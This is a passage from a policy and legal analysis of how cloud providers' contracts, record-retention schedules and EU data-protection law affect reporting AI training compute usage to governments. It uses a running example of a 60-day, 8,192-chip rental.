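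Section 5 gives much less protection to a company's total usage figure. The customer would have to argue that AWS misled it by omission, for example by advertising strict privacy without mentioning that this privacy didn't extend to usage figures. That argument is weak because AWS publishes its definitions and the customers here are large firms with lawyers to read them. The Commission, as a federal agency, might also be reluctant to sue a provider that had cooperated with another part of the federal government.

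Even a customer that proved a breach might recover little. AWS excludes liability for lost profits, customers and goodwill, the losses a company would most likely suffer if its training plans leaked. It caps other damages at what the customer paid for the services concerned in the previous 12 months. At an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, the cap for the 60-day rental would be about $24 million, but the company would still need to show a loss that AWS had not excluded.

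Customers in the European Union have a stronger position if their contract is with AWS's Luxembourg company, because neither the exclusions nor the cap then applies to wilful misconduct. Joining a voluntary reporting programme is a deliberate act, so a customer that could establish a breach might also argue that it was wilful.

Customers of the US company usually have to take disputes to individual arbitration, where there is no judge or jury and court review is limited. An arbitrator could decide what AWS's silence means without setting a precedent that other customers could rely on. The customer also has to pay for the time AWS's lawyers and staff spend answering a subpoena or other compulsory order connected with someone else's claim about the customer's use of the services.

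### Negotiated terms

A company that rents 8,192 chips can ask its provider for better terms. From AWS, it would want a signed agreement that makes its metered usage confidential, even though AWS generates the figures, and that requires AWS to notify it before giving them to any government. An ordinary non-disclosure agreement might cover only what the customer tells AWS, which would exclude metered usage.

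Linking a subsidiary's AWS accounts to its parent's doesn't by itself extend the parent's negotiated terms to the subsidiary. Those terms apply only if the AWS company that contracts with the subsidiary has also signed the parent's agreement. A lab's European subsidiary could therefore be renting chips on the standard terms even though its American parent had negotiated strict confidentiality.

Microsoft's data protection addendum prevails over conflicting terms in the customer's other agreements with Microsoft. A customer that negotiates a stricter rule on government requests would be safer amending the addendum to include it, because Microsoft could argue that the addendum overrides a rule in the main contract.

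*Standard amendmends to the Microsoft Customer Agreement*, a page by the reseller Bechtle, lists Microsoft's standard amendments for some kinds of customer, including one that adapts the addendum for Switzerland and others for customers bound by professional secrecy. An AI developer would not normally be bound by professional secrecy, though a hospital training a diagnostic model might be.

Regulators have also negotiated over the standard text, and those that can tell public bodies and companies to stop using a product have more leverage than almost any single customer. According to PPC Land, German authorities found that the September 2022 edition of Microsoft's addendum did not meet European requirements for contracts with processors. Hesse's data protection commissioner then negotiated with Microsoft for three years over seven deficiencies, and concluded in November 2025 that organizations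 could use Microsoft 365 lawfully.

### How the terms change

If a contract prevents a provider from making regular reports, the provider can try to change it. AWS can do this by posting a new version, which a customer accepts by continuing to use the services. The company in the example could object and leave, but in the middle of a 60-day training run, it would have to find thousands of chips elsewhere and move its checkpoints to them.

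AWS promises never to make its policies materially less protective of personal information it has already collected without informing the affected customers and giving them a choice. Suppose that on day 30 of the rental AWS posted a new privacy notice allowing quarterly reports that name the staff who launch large jobs. It could apply the new rule to entries logged from then on, but it would have to inform the company and offer a choice before applying the rule to the day 1 entry for the engineer who launched the machines. The promise would not cover the company's chip-hours on either date.

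Microsoft's terms are more stable, because the edition of the addendum in force when a customer buys or renews a subscription applies until that subscription ends. Microsoft may attach different terms to new features, but if those terms are materially worse, the customer can decline the feature without losing existing functions.

Under an exception for government requirements, Microsoft may "modify or terminate" a product in any country where it faces a rule that doesn't apply to businesses generally, where a requirement makes it a hardship to continue without changes, or where it believes that the addendum may conflict with a legal obligation. A duty to report large customers would meet the first condition if it applied only to cloud providers. The exception would then let Microsoft change the product, for example by ending rentals of large clusters in that country or building reporting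 into the service. It is less clear whether Microsoft could also rewrite its promises on disclosure in the middle of a subscription. The exception appears under the limits on updating the addendum, which suggests that it could, but the operative words don't mention modifying the addendum's terms. The exception doesn't cover a voluntary programme, which is neither a requirement nor an obligation.

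The addendum is fixed, but the documents around it change much more often. Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* (2026) has 23 dated entries for the product terms between November 2025 and November 2026, and eight of them involve the privacy and security terms. Most of the eight concern product names, data locations and lists of covered services, and none mentions disclosure to governments. An August 2026 entry records that Microsoft added a product called Web IQ to the table of exceptions to the addendum. The promises on Processed Data do not apply to products excluded this way, so a customer has to check the table before relying on them.

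Each subscription keeps its own edition of the addendum, so Microsoft's customers do not all have the same contract at the same time. A company that renewed in April 2026 and one that renewed in late November could have different editions for most of a year. If Microsoft rewrote the addendum to permit voluntary reports, it would have to exclude from those reports any customer whose older edition forbade them, or ask each of those customers for permission.

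## How long usage and billing records are kept

Even when disclosure is permitted, a provider can give a government only the records it still has. Heim and colleagues' idea of leaving records with the provider until a warrant arrives fails if the provider has already deleted them. Providers keep content, customer-held metrics, internal telemetry and billing records for different periods, which start from different events.

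### Content after the account closes

The end of a training run does not set a deadline for deleting the customer's content. The company in the example can leave its checkpoints in rented storage for years if it keeps paying, or delete them the day the run finishes.

Cloud providers keep customer content for a limited time after the customer leaves. AWS keeps it for up to 90 days after an account closes and then deletes whatever remains, according to the part of its privacy notice that covers the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. Microsoft keeps Customer Data for 90 days after a subscription ends so that the customer can extract it, then deletes it within another 90 days. Google's data processing addendum has for years allowed up to 180 days for deletion.

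Usage logs that a customer has exported to its own cloud storage are arguably content too, so they follow the same timetable. If the customer closes its account without moving the logs, it will lose them along with the model weights.

### Metrics in the customer's account

Metrics lose detail as they age. According to *GetMetricStatistics*, part of the manual for AWS's CloudWatch monitoring service, AWS keeps one-minute readings for 15 days. It then merges them into five-minute figures, which it keeps until day 63, and finally into hourly figures, which it keeps until day 455.

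Google keeps most metrics from rented machines, and from the Kubernetes software that spreads a job across them, for 24 months, but only at ten-minute intervals after the first six weeks. Google Cloud's *Cloud Monitoring quotas and limits* lists a six-week retention period for many other types of metric. Once every reading in a series has expired, Google deletes the series itself, according to Google Cloud's *Retention and latency of metric data*. Someone searching later therefore can't tell an expired metric from one that was never collected.

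Microsoft stores most Azure metrics for 93 days. Customers can copy them to a log workspace and keep them there for up to 12 years, as VenkateshDodda-MSFT (2024), a Microsoft employee, explained in *How can we query data to show on chart metrics of past 6 months?*

Losing the one-minute readings barely affects a compute estimate, which needs only the average utilization over the whole rental. For one chip running for 60 days, 1,440 hourly averages give the same overall average as 86,400 one-minute readings. But a training job that pauses for two minutes to save a checkpoint leaves a clear dip in one-minute data. Once only hourly data remains, AWS can still return each hour's minimum, so an investigator could see that utilization fell at some point in the hour, but not when or for how long. That makes it harder to tell one large run from a series of small ones.

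Usage metrics can be retained only if they were collected, and AWS collects some GPU metrics only when the customer sets this up. On ordinary AWS machines, GPU utilization and power draw come from an agent that the customer has to configure, according to AWS's *Collect NVIDIA GPU metrics*. For one managed container service, AWS's *Amazon ECS Managed Instances now supports NVIDIA GPU metrics* (2026) announced metrics for individual GPUs, available only to customers who turn on an optional monitoring feature. A customer that sets up neither may have no GPU utilization history in CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service.

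Google collects some chip metrics from outside the customer's machine, as abhijithmp and Ketkar describe in *GCE GPU monitoring guide*. These include health checks and error rates on the links between chips. They are available on Google's A3 Mega machines and several newer types, but only for reserved capacity, not for Spot machines, which Google rents at a discount and can take back at short notice. A company planning a 60-day run on 8,192 chips would probably reserve them.

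A surviving "utilization" figure may also measure how much of the time a chip was busy, while the compute formula needs the share of its peak speed that it achieved. AWS reports the percentage of time that at least one program was running on the chip, and Google Cloud's accelerator metric for Kubernetes is also a percentage of time. A chip can be running code 95% of the time while doing arithmetic at 40% of its peak speed. If an agency put 95% into the formula for the 60-day rental, it would get 4.0 × 10^25 operations instead of 1.7 × 10^25.

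### Logs of who launched the machines

Activity logs link a company's chip-hours to the engineer who gave the command. At AWS and Microsoft, they expire sooner than the metrics do. AWS gives customers 90 days of management events, such as the creation of a machine, unless they set up a longer record, according to its *Working with CloudTrail event history*. Azure also deletes these events after 90 days, according to Microsoft's *Activity log in Azure Monitor*, and no other Azure log records who created a machine. Customers can export the entries and keep them for up to 12 years. Microsoft keeps sign-in logs for seven days on its free identity service and 30 days on the paid versions.

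Google Cloud keeps logs of administrative activity for 400 days, and customers cannot shorten that period or delete the entries. It keeps most other logs, including those from applications and from Google's own services, for 30 days unless the customer chooses a different period.

### Internal telemetry

The retention periods for customers' metrics and logs do not necessarily apply to a provider's internal copies. For example, AWS customers can look up the past 90 days of events in the event history, but AWS may erase those events from its own systems on a different schedule.

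Google comes closest to publishing an internal schedule. Google Cloud keeps most types of Service Data for up to 180 days, depending on the type. It keeps some for longer, sometimes more than a year, to investigate fraud, abuse and security problems, and it retains data when a subpoena or other enforceable legal process requires it. When a period ends, Google deletes or anonymizes the data, although copies remain in encrypted backups for a limited time. Because Service Data means personal information, the 180-day period does not limit how long Google may keep records of a company's chip-hours. For example, Google could remove an engineer's identity from the record of a machine launch and keep the number of machines indefinitely.

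AWS sets no general retention period for personal information and keeps it for as long as its stated purposes or the law require. When a customer changes or deletes account details, AWS usually keeps the earlier version, so a company that replaced its billing address after a training run has probably not erased the old one.

Microsoft's schedule of 90 days plus another 90 also applies to personal data stored in its online services, unless the addendum authorizes Microsoft to keep that data. The schedule has no separate period for billing records or for usage figures that don't identify anyone.

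None of the three companies publishes how long it keeps internal utilization, power or fault readings that do not relate to a person, so a regulator designing a reporting scheme would have to ask each one. Capacity planners have a reason to want years of history, but minute-by-minute readings from hundreds of thousands of chips are expensive to store.

### Minimum periods for bills

Billing records last longest because tax and accounting laws require businesses to keep them. Google Cloud typically keeps payment and billing information for at least five years. After an account closes, AWS may keep invoices and contact details for tax and accounting purposes, but it does not say for how long.

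The legal minimum retention period depends on the country. US tax law requires a business to keep records for as long as they may matter to its tax returns, which usually means at least three years. Irish company law requires companies to keep accounting records for six years, and Google and Microsoft contract with many European customers through Irish companies. Luxembourg, where AWS has its main European company, requires ten years. Germany cut its period for invoices from ten years to eight in 2025.

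These laws preserve invoices better than the usage measurements behind them. European value-added tax rules require an invoice to show the extent and nature of the service and the date of supply. A provider could comply by listing the machine type and total hours on the invoice, then delete the hourly metering records once the period for disputing the bill had ended.

US export-control rules require companies to keep records of the transactions they cover for five years. If an agency asks for such a record, even informally, the company may not destroy it without the agency's written permission. A provider that ships AI chips from the United States to its own data centre in Malaysia must keep the shipping and licence records. But renting those chips to a customer is not normally an export, so the rules do not generally require the provider to keep the customer's usage records. The retention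 period under US sanctions rules rose from five years to ten in March 2025, but those rules also cover only particular transactions.

Neither US nor EU law sets a general minimum period for keeping chip utilization or power readings. A 2024 EU cybersecurity regulation requires cloud and other digital providers to keep security logs, but lets each provider decide for how long.

### The European limit on keeping personal data

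European law also limits how long providers may keep personal data. Under the **storage limitation** principle, in Article 5(1)(e) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organization may keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as its purposes require. The GDPR sets no number of days, but it requires controllers to tell people either the period or the criteria for deciding it, which is why AWS can publish criteria without figures. Violations can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

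In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice applied the principle to Digi, a Hungarian internet and television company. Digi had copied customer records into a test database after a technical fault and left them there long after fixing the fault. The court held that Digi could not keep the copy for longer than it needed for the tests and repairs, even though it had lawfully collected the original records. By the same reasoning, a cloud provider that logs an engineer's name for debugging should delete it from the log when the debugging is finished, even if the same name appears lawfully on an invoice.

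A provider therefore can't keep named logs for years merely because a government might ask for them. A law requiring retention would give the provider a purpose for keeping them, although European courts have struck down several such laws for telecommunications data. The principle does not apply to a company's total chip-hours, which the provider can keep after removing the names.

### India's rule for cloud providers

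India has set long minimum periods specifically for cloud providers. In April 2022 CERT-In, the government's computer emergency response team, issued directions requiring service providers, data centres and companies to keep logs of all their computer systems for a rolling 180 days. Cloud providers must also keep details of each customer for at least five years after the customer leaves. These include:

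- the customer's verified name, address and contact numbers
- its ownership
- the dates of hire and the stated purpose
- the IP addresses it used

The 2024 US proposal on foreign cloud customers would have required providers to keep identity records for only two years. Most of India's directions took effect in June 2022, and the duty to verify customers' details followed in September. The original text required companies to keep the logs in India, but CERT-In later accepted copies kept abroad if a company could produce them on request. Several VPN providers, which faced the same customer-record rule, removed their servers from India rather than comply. A hosting company challenged the directions in the Delhi High Court in 2022, but they were still in force in 2025.

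The five-year list does not include the number of machines or chip-hours, so after 180 days an Indian agency relying on the directions alone could learn who rented computers, when and for what declared purpose, but not how many they rented.

### A request ten months later

Suppose an agency asks about the 60-day rental ten months after it ended. The newest usage records are then about 305 days old and the oldest about 365. Assume the company still has its account and the agency has legal authority to obtain whatever exists.

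| Record | AWS | Google Cloud | Microsoft Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices | Should survive | Survive | Should survive |
| Chip metrics | Hourly, if the customer set up collection | Ten-minute intervals for most machine metrics | Gone, unless the customer exported them |
| Log of who launched the machines | Gone from the event history, unless the customer kept its own record | Survives in full | Gone, unless the customer exported it |
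| Internal telemetry | Period unpublished | Most personal details gone; period for the rest unpublished | Period unpublished |
| Checkpoints and training data | If the customer kept them | If the customer kept them | If the customer kept them |

All three providers should still be able to supply the ceiling of 4.2 × 10^25 operations, which depends only on the invoice and the chip's specification. If the company reserved the chips, the invoice may include paid hours when the machines sat idle, but the figure is still a ceiling. A monthly invoice will not show the day the total passed a threshold.

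The estimate of 1.7 × 10^25 is harder to recover. At Azure, the agency would have to use a default utilization rate unless it could obtain exported metrics or undisclosed internal readings. At AWS, a customer that had configured the monitoring agent would still have hourly readings. AWS returns at most 1,440 readings per request, enough for 60 days of hourly data, so collecting one metric for the whole cluster would take 8,192 requests. The readings would show how much of the time each chip was busy, which the agency would still need to convert into the amount of arithmetic done. Hourly power readings, if the monitoring agent collected them, would help show whether the chips were heavily loaded.

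Google has the best surviving evidence. If the company used Kubernetes with Google's chip-monitoring package, Google Cloud collects metrics that include each chip's unique identifier and model name. The agency could count the distinct chips and compare the total with the invoice. It could also use log entries to identify the engineer who launched the machines, but the first of those entries would expire about five weeks later.

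If the company deleted its checkpoints, an old invoice might still show how much storage it had paid for. The invoice would cover everything in storage, so it would be weak evidence of the model's size.

If the company had closed its account on the last day of the run, its content, including any logs it had exported to storage in that account, would be gone under the published schedules. The invoices and some account details should remain.

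A standing duty to report would avoid much of this loss if the provider did the calculations before the records expired. Avellar and Grunewald propose twice-yearly reports, so the oldest usage in each report would be about six months old when the reporting period closed. By then, Azure's standard metrics would cover only the second half of the period. Microsoft would therefore need to calculate utilization every month or two and store the results, or rely on internal readings whose retention period it does not publish.

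## When usage records are personal data and who answers for them

The GDPR, including its limit on storage, applies only to personal data. Whether an engineer or a data-protection authority can use it to challenge a report therefore depends first on whether the report contains personal data.

A record counts as personal data only if it relates to a living person and someone can work out who that person is. The most detailed recent guidance on both points is *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data-protection authorities. The guidelines are a draft, and their wording may still change because they were open for consultation until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

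### Figures about a company

Recital 14 of the GDPR's explanatory preamble excludes data about legal persons, including a company's name, legal form and contact details. The company's chip-hours are therefore normally outside the GDPR. The power draw and fault reports of its 1,024 machines are also normally outside it, because they describe hardware.

The EDPB says information can relate to a person by its content, purpose or effect. An employee's personnel file relates to the employee by its content. A car's service record relates to the mechanic by its purpose if someone uses it to judge the mechanic's productivity. Taxi location data collected to plan better routes can relate to the drivers by its effect, because it also shows when they take breaks. Launch logs are much like the taxi data. A provider may keep them for capacity planning, but they also show when a particular engineer was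 working.

Even a company's total can become personal data this way. If a ministry uses a start-up's chip-hours to decide whether to bar its sole founder from renting chips again, the figure relates to the founder by its purpose. The same figure for a corporation with 3,000 employees, in a report on the corporation's total use, has no such link to any one person.

Some company names also identify people. In 2010 the EU's Court of Justice held that a legal person can claim data protection if its official title identifies a natural person. The case concerned the online publication of farm subsidies paid to Volker und Markus Schecke, a partnership named after its partners. In a 2025 Czech case about health ministry contracts, the court held that the name, signature and contact details of a company's representative are that person's personal data. An identity report listing directors and signatories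 therefore contains personal data, however large the customer is.

A sole trader is not legally separate from the person who runs the business, so an invoice to one is personal data, including the hours and the price. Few sole traders would appear in a threshold notice. A freelance developer who rents one eight-chip machine for 60 days uses 11,520 chip-hours, or at most 4.1 × 10^22 operations, about 1/240 of the EU's 10^25 threshold. But a usage feed covering every customer would include the developer.

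### Logins, addresses and codes

The log entry for the launch of the 1,024 instances might contain a login name, an IP address (the number that identifies a connection to the internet) and a random code for the user. A login such as "j.devries" followed by the company's domain identifies the engineer directly, but identifying the engineer from the IP address or the code takes more work.

In *Patrick Breyer v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2016), a German politician tried to stop federal websites from storing visitors' IP addresses. The websites saw only a number that could change with each connection, while the visitor's internet provider had the matching name. The Court of Justice ruled that the address was personal data for the website operator if the operator could legally identify the visitor with the internet provider's help. This could be so even if the operator had to go through the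 authorities, for example after a cyberattack. A method of identification does not count if the law prohibits it, or if it would take so much time, money and labour that the risk of identification is insignificant in practice.

The cloud provider in the example can identify the engineer without anyone's help, because it stores the address beside the login. A ministry that received only the address would be in the same position as the German websites and would need the internet provider's help. If the address belongs to the company's office network, the internet provider may be able to name only the company, and the ministry would need the company's records to find the engineer.

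The random code raises the question that the Court of Justice addressed in *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that handles failing banks, had collected comments from the shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank. It replaced their names with codes, kept the key, and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, found that the Board should have told the shareholders and creditors that Deloitte would receive their comments. A lower court ruled for the Board in 2023, but the Court of Justice set that judgment aside.

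According to Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025), the CJEU held in that case that the comments related to their authors because they expressed personal opinions. It also rejected the EDPS's view that coded data are always personal data. A&O Shearman's *CJEU clarifies concept of personal data for a transfer of pseudonymised data* quotes the judgment's finding that such data are not personal "in all cases and for every person". The data may be anonymous for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify the person behind a code, while remaining personal for the sender.

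Suppose the log shows that user 58213 launched the machines at 14:05. The provider has the key, so the entry is personal data in its hands. Microsoft expressly accepts in its data protection addendum that pseudonymized identifiers are personal data. Whether the entry is also personal data in a ministry's hands depends on the ministry's powers. The EDPB considers that if the law gives a recipient a way to obtain the missing information, the recipient is reasonably likely to use it. A ministry that can order the provider to name user 58213 would therefore hold personal data even if it had never given such an order. The EDPB also warns against arguing that the recipient has no motive to identify anyone, because motives change and are hard to prove.

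A government that wanted to receive only anonymous data could prohibit the ministry from seeking the key. The EDPB generally assumes that people obey the law, so a statutory ban can count towards making the data anonymous, unless evidence shows a concrete risk that someone will break it. It does not treat a contractual promise as a legal ban, since the parties can revise or ignore it. A promise in a voluntary reporting agreement that the ministry "will not attempt to identify users" would therefore help only as a supplement to technical measures.

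The EDPB adds that a person can be identified without a name if they can be distinguished from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently. If every quarterly report used the same code for the same engineer, the ministry could follow the engineer's launches for years. It isn't clear how far this argument holds after *EDPS v SRB*, since Deloitte also received a code with each comment. A provider could avoid the problem by leaving out user codes, since counting chip-hours doesn't require them.

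Many of the "users" in such a log are programs. Scheduling software often launches machines under a service account, an identity that belongs to a program. The account's ID doesn't identify a person unless the log also records who started the job.

| Record | In the provider's hands | In the hands of a ministry that receives only this record |
|---|---|---|
| A company's total chip-hours | Not personal data, with exceptions for very small firms | Not personal data, unless the ministry uses it to judge an individual |
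| An administrator's login name | Personal data | Personal data |
| An administrator's IP address | Personal data | Personal data if the ministry has a lawful and practical route to the name |
| A random user code | Personal data | Personal data if the ministry can obtain the key |
| A sole trader's invoice | Personal data | Personal data |

A provider that sends the ministry only codes still has a duty to inform people. PPC Land's *Court clarifies personal data definition in pseudonymized transfers* quotes the court's ruling that, for this duty, identifiability "must be assessed at the time of collection" and from the controller's point of view. So a provider that already plans to send coded logs to a ministry must tell the engineers about this recipient when it collects their details, even if the ministry will never learn who they are.

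### The proposal to change the definition

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding a version of this reasoning to the GDPR as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. National Law Review's *Towards a Contextual Concept of Personal Data Under the GDPR* (2026) reproduces the proposed text. Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for an organization that cannot identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use. The information would not become personal data for that organization merely because a later recipient could identify the person.

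The second rule would matter if an auditor stood between the provider and the government, as Avellar and Grunewald's plan allows. The auditor might receive coded logs that it cannot decode and pass them to an agency that can. The EDPB reads the case law to mean that passing the logs on makes them personal data for the auditor too. Under the Commission's text, the GDPR would not apply to the auditor merely because the agency might identify someone.

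EDPB and EDPS (2026) urged lawmakers to reject the change, arguing that it went beyond the court's decisions and would significantly narrow the concept of personal data. National Law Review disagreed, saying the two bodies had read one passage of the judgment too broadly.

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, announced on 21 October its own position in *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), the Council would leave the definition unchanged and add an Article 25a on when coded data are personal. The same data could be personal for a controller and its processors but not for an independent recipient with no realistic means of identification.

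The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports that critics read the Council's text very differently. They say user IDs and IP addresses would regularly fall outside the GDPR, and companies would largely decide for themselves whether they held personal data. Their concern is stronger for online advertisers, which often know people only by a code, than for a cloud provider that has the engineer's name in the account records. The provider's own logs would remain personal data under either reading of *EDPS v SRB*, and the change would mostly affect whoever receives them.

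None of this is law yet. As of 24 November 2026, negotiations could not begin until the European Parliament adopted its position, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). In *Brussels Tries to Fix the GDPR Without Making It Worse*, Barczentewicz counted more than 1,000 amendments in Parliament and expected talks to continue into 2027.

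### Who is the controller of telemetry

Once a record is personal data, the controller must have a legal ground for using it, tell people about the use and respond when they ask for a copy. A processor has fewer duties of its own.

Under Google Cloud's *Cloud Data Processing Addendum (Customers)*, Google is a processor of the personal data in customer content. It declares itself the controller of Service Data and names Google Cloud EMEA Ltd as the responsible company. If the customer's contract is with another Google company, that company is the controller for billing only. An engineer in Lyon who wants a copy of the launch logs can therefore ask Google directly. An employer that has signed a Service Data Addendum is itself a controller, so it has to explain its own purposes to its staff.

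Microsoft's role depends on why it uses the data, so it can be both a processor and a controller of the same log entry. When Microsoft uses the entry to keep the machines running, it is a processor acting on the customer's documented instructions, which are the contract, the product documentation and the customer's configuration of the service. If the customer is a processor for someone else, Microsoft is a subprocessor. When Microsoft uses the entry for billing or capacity planning, it is an independent controller and accepts a controller's duties under the GDPR. If an engineer who works for the customer asks Microsoft for the entry, Microsoft may therefore refer the engineer to the employer for the use it makes as a processor and answer directly for the use it makes as a controller.

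The division affects reports to governments because, under Article 28(10) of the GDPR, a processor that decides for itself why and how to use personal data becomes a controller for that use. If Microsoft chose to send named launch logs to a ministry, it could not rely on its role as the customer's processor and would need its own legal ground, which the next section covers. A processor also can't avoid the GDPR by arguing that it doesn't know who the users are. The EDPB judges data held by a processor from the controller's perspective, so logs that the customer can trace to individual users are personal data for the provider handling them on the customer's behalf.

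Contracts don't settle these roles conclusively, because under the GDPR they depend on who actually makes the decisions. PPC Land reports that Austria's data protection authority ordered Microsoft in February 2026 to stop tracking schoolchildren, and found that the US parent controlled product development, although Microsoft's Irish company handles its EU contracts. A party can be a joint controller of data it never sees, as the Court of Justice held in 2018 about the operator of a Facebook page who received only anonymous visitor statistics. By analogy, a ministry that designed a voluntary reporting scheme and had auditors hold the logs might share responsibility for them.

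### What the Dutch government found

Public bodies have examined providers' telemetry more closely than most private customers could. SLM Rijk, the Dutch central government purchasing office that negotiates with Microsoft, Google and AWS, hired the consultancy Privacy Company to carry out data protection impact assessments. The GDPR requires these risk studies before certain kinds of high-risk processing.

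For the first, published in November 2018, Privacy Company ran Microsoft's Office software in test conditions, recorded the data it sent out, and compared that data with Microsoft's documents and answers. It found that Microsoft collected between 23,000 and 25,000 types of event from Office, and that 20 to 30 engineering teams worked with the data. Some events could include the subject line of an email or a sentence that a user had put through a language tool. Microsoft regarded itself as a processor, but it decided on its own what to collect and why. Privacy Company concluded that Microsoft and the government were joint controllers, and identified eight high risks.

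Microsoft then agreed to a contract that limited its purposes for processing data, and it gave administrators controls over the telemetry and users a tool for viewing it. A follow-up in July 2019 found the eight risks resolved in the desktop version of Office, but not in the web and mobile versions. Later that year, Microsoft revised its standard terms for commercial customers worldwide and accepted the role of controller for some of its own administrative purposes. The split in today's addendum comes from that change.

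The assessment of Google's office suite, now called Workspace, followed in 2021. It drew on similar tests and on requests for copies of the testers' own data. Privacy Company disputed Google's claim to be the sole controller of records about individuals' use of the service, and found that Google had reserved the right to process data for too many purposes. The Dutch data protection authority advised schools to stop using the product if the problems remained. In July 2021 Google agreed to act as a processor for most of those records and to keep a short list of purposes for which it would remain controller. Its Service Data Addendum also moves control towards the customer, though not every customer has this addendum.

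Most of Privacy Company's findings about the office products do not apply to rented chips. Office software runs on thousands of employees' devices and can record what each of them types, opens and sends. In a 60-day training run, a few engineers launch the machines and the hardware generates nearly all the telemetry. The findings on roles apply much better, because a cloud provider can also collect records as a processor and then decide on new uses for them.

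The 2023 Dutch assessment of AWS is closer to the running example because it covered cloud infrastructure, including virtual machines and storage. It appears to have found no remaining high risks once AWS and the government had agreed on terms and government bodies took the recommended precautions. Because those terms were negotiated, the result is weaker evidence for a company that rents chips under AWS's standard agreement.

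### The Commission's Microsoft contract and the Hessian review

In 2021, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) began investigating the European Commission's use of Microsoft 365, a package of online office services. It worked mainly from the contract and the Commission's records of how data moved, under a regulation that applies GDPR-style rules to EU institutions. In March 2024, it found that the Commission had not specified clearly enough which personal data Microsoft could collect and for what purposes, and had not properly protected data sent outside Europe. It gave the Commission until 9 December 2024 to fix the contract and suspend transfers to countries without an EU decision recognising their data protection as adequate.

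The Commission and Microsoft challenged the decision in court. The Commission also specified the types of data and the purposes of processing, restricted transfers, and obtained stronger terms on when Microsoft could disclose data. The EDPS closed its enforcement in July 2025 after finding that the violations had been remedied.

This decision concerned office software, and the customer was the infringer, but its reasoning about the purposes of data collection also applies to a European university or ministry that rents chips. If a public customer's contract lets the provider collect "usage data" for loosely described purposes, the customer may be breaking the rules before anyone reports anything to a government.

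Hesse's data protection commissioner based the favourable November 2025 conclusion on Microsoft 365, already mentioned, on negotiations over the contract and Microsoft's explanations of it, not on tests of the software. One of the seven deficiencies was that Microsoft gave too little warning before adding new subprocessors, the outside firms that handle customers' data for it. Microsoft responded with a detailed list of these firms and six months' notice for most of them. As PPC Land points out, Microsoft then cut the notice to 30 days for subprocessors that support AI functions, although customers can keep a new subprocessor disabled until six months after the notice.

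The Hessian conclusion rests on the contract, so it helps Azure customers somewhat, since they have the same addendum. But it does not show which records Azure actually collects from a cluster of rented chips. Someone would have to test the cluster to find out, as Privacy Company tested Office.

### Taking people out of a report

A provider can keep a report outside the GDPR by making sure it relates to no identifiable person. The easiest way is to build the report from company-level fields: the customer's legal name, the chip type, the chip-hours and the dates. The provider should leave out free text, because even a cluster name such as "maria-test" can identify a person.

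If the provider starts with records about individuals, it has to anonymize them. The EDPB proposes three criteria:

- **No record isolation:** the data contain no unique combination of values that relates to a single individual.
- **No linkage:** nobody can match a record to information about the same person in another dataset.
- **No inference:** nobody can use the data to learn something specific and meaningful about an identifiable person.

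Data that meet all three criteria are safely anonymous. If they fail one, they may still be anonymous, but the provider has to investigate further. A launch log with the names removed would probably fail the first. If it lists the time, region and number of machines, only one entry will show 1,024 instances starting at 14:05, and a colleague could link it to the engineer who was on shift.

Totals are safer, but someone may be able to work out one person's figure from them. The EDPB gives the example of a company that pays its six engineers €550,000 in all. If another report shows that five of them together earn €480,000, the sixth must earn €70,000. The same subtraction works on launch counts. If one table attributes 1,024 launches to a company's six administrators and another attributes 900 to the five on its platform team, the remaining administrator made 124. Each table would count as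 anonymous if nobody could obtain the other, so a provider has to check a new report against those it has already sent.

A total can also reveal something about every member of a group. In another EDPB example, a manager learns that no one on the team gave the company's culture a score above three, and so knows that every member is critical of it. Similarly, if a report on cybersecurity practices showed that none of a customer's five administrators uses two-step login, anyone who knew who the administrators were would learn this about each of them.

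Subtraction can also reveal a company's usage. If only two customers rent large clusters in a region, either can subtract its own use from a published regional total and learn the other's. The GDPR gives the exposed company no remedy, because the figure is about a company, not a person. The company would have to rely on a confidentiality clause, if it has one.

Anonymizing personal data is itself processing, so the provider needs a legal basis for it and must tell people about it. The EDPB also expects the provider to keep a record of how it tested the anonymized data. If the provider keeps the original logs, it must still comply with the GDPR for them, even when the ministry's copy is anonymous.

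If a file covers 400 companies and one sole trader, the EDPB would treat the entire file as containing personal data, and so subject to the GDPR, unless the provider and the ministry handle the sole trader's row separately. The provider could leave out customers below a minimum size, which would remove nearly all sole traders, or put sole traders in a separate file. It would also need to recheck old reports from time to time, because the EDPB expects AI agents to make re-identification cheaper, and a file that is anonymous when the ministry receives it may not stay anonymous.

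## Reporting to governments under European data-protection law

A provider can report a count of chip-hours without naming anyone, but an identity report has to name directors and owners. Even a threshold notice might name an administrator as the ministry's contact. To report these names, the provider needs one of the six legal grounds in Article 6(1) of the GDPR (official text on EUR-Lex). Permission in the customer's contract does not replace a legal ground.

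Three of the six legal grounds for processing personal data seldom fit. Consent is unreliable because engineers and administrators could withdraw it at any time. The contract ground covers only contracts with the person concerned, and the customer here is a company. Even with a sole trader, reporting to a ministry is not necessary to perform the contract, because the provider can rent out chips without it. The vital-interests ground roughly means saving a life, and a 60-day training run rarely involves that. The remaining grounds are a legal obligation, a task in the public interest, and legitimate interests.

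### A duty to report

Article 6(1)(c) allows a controller to use personal data when necessary to comply with a legal obligation. Under Article 6(3), the obligation must come from EU law or from the law of a member state that governs the controller. That law must set the purpose, serve a public interest and be proportionate. A US statute therefore doesn't qualify, and neither does an agreement between a provider and a ministry.

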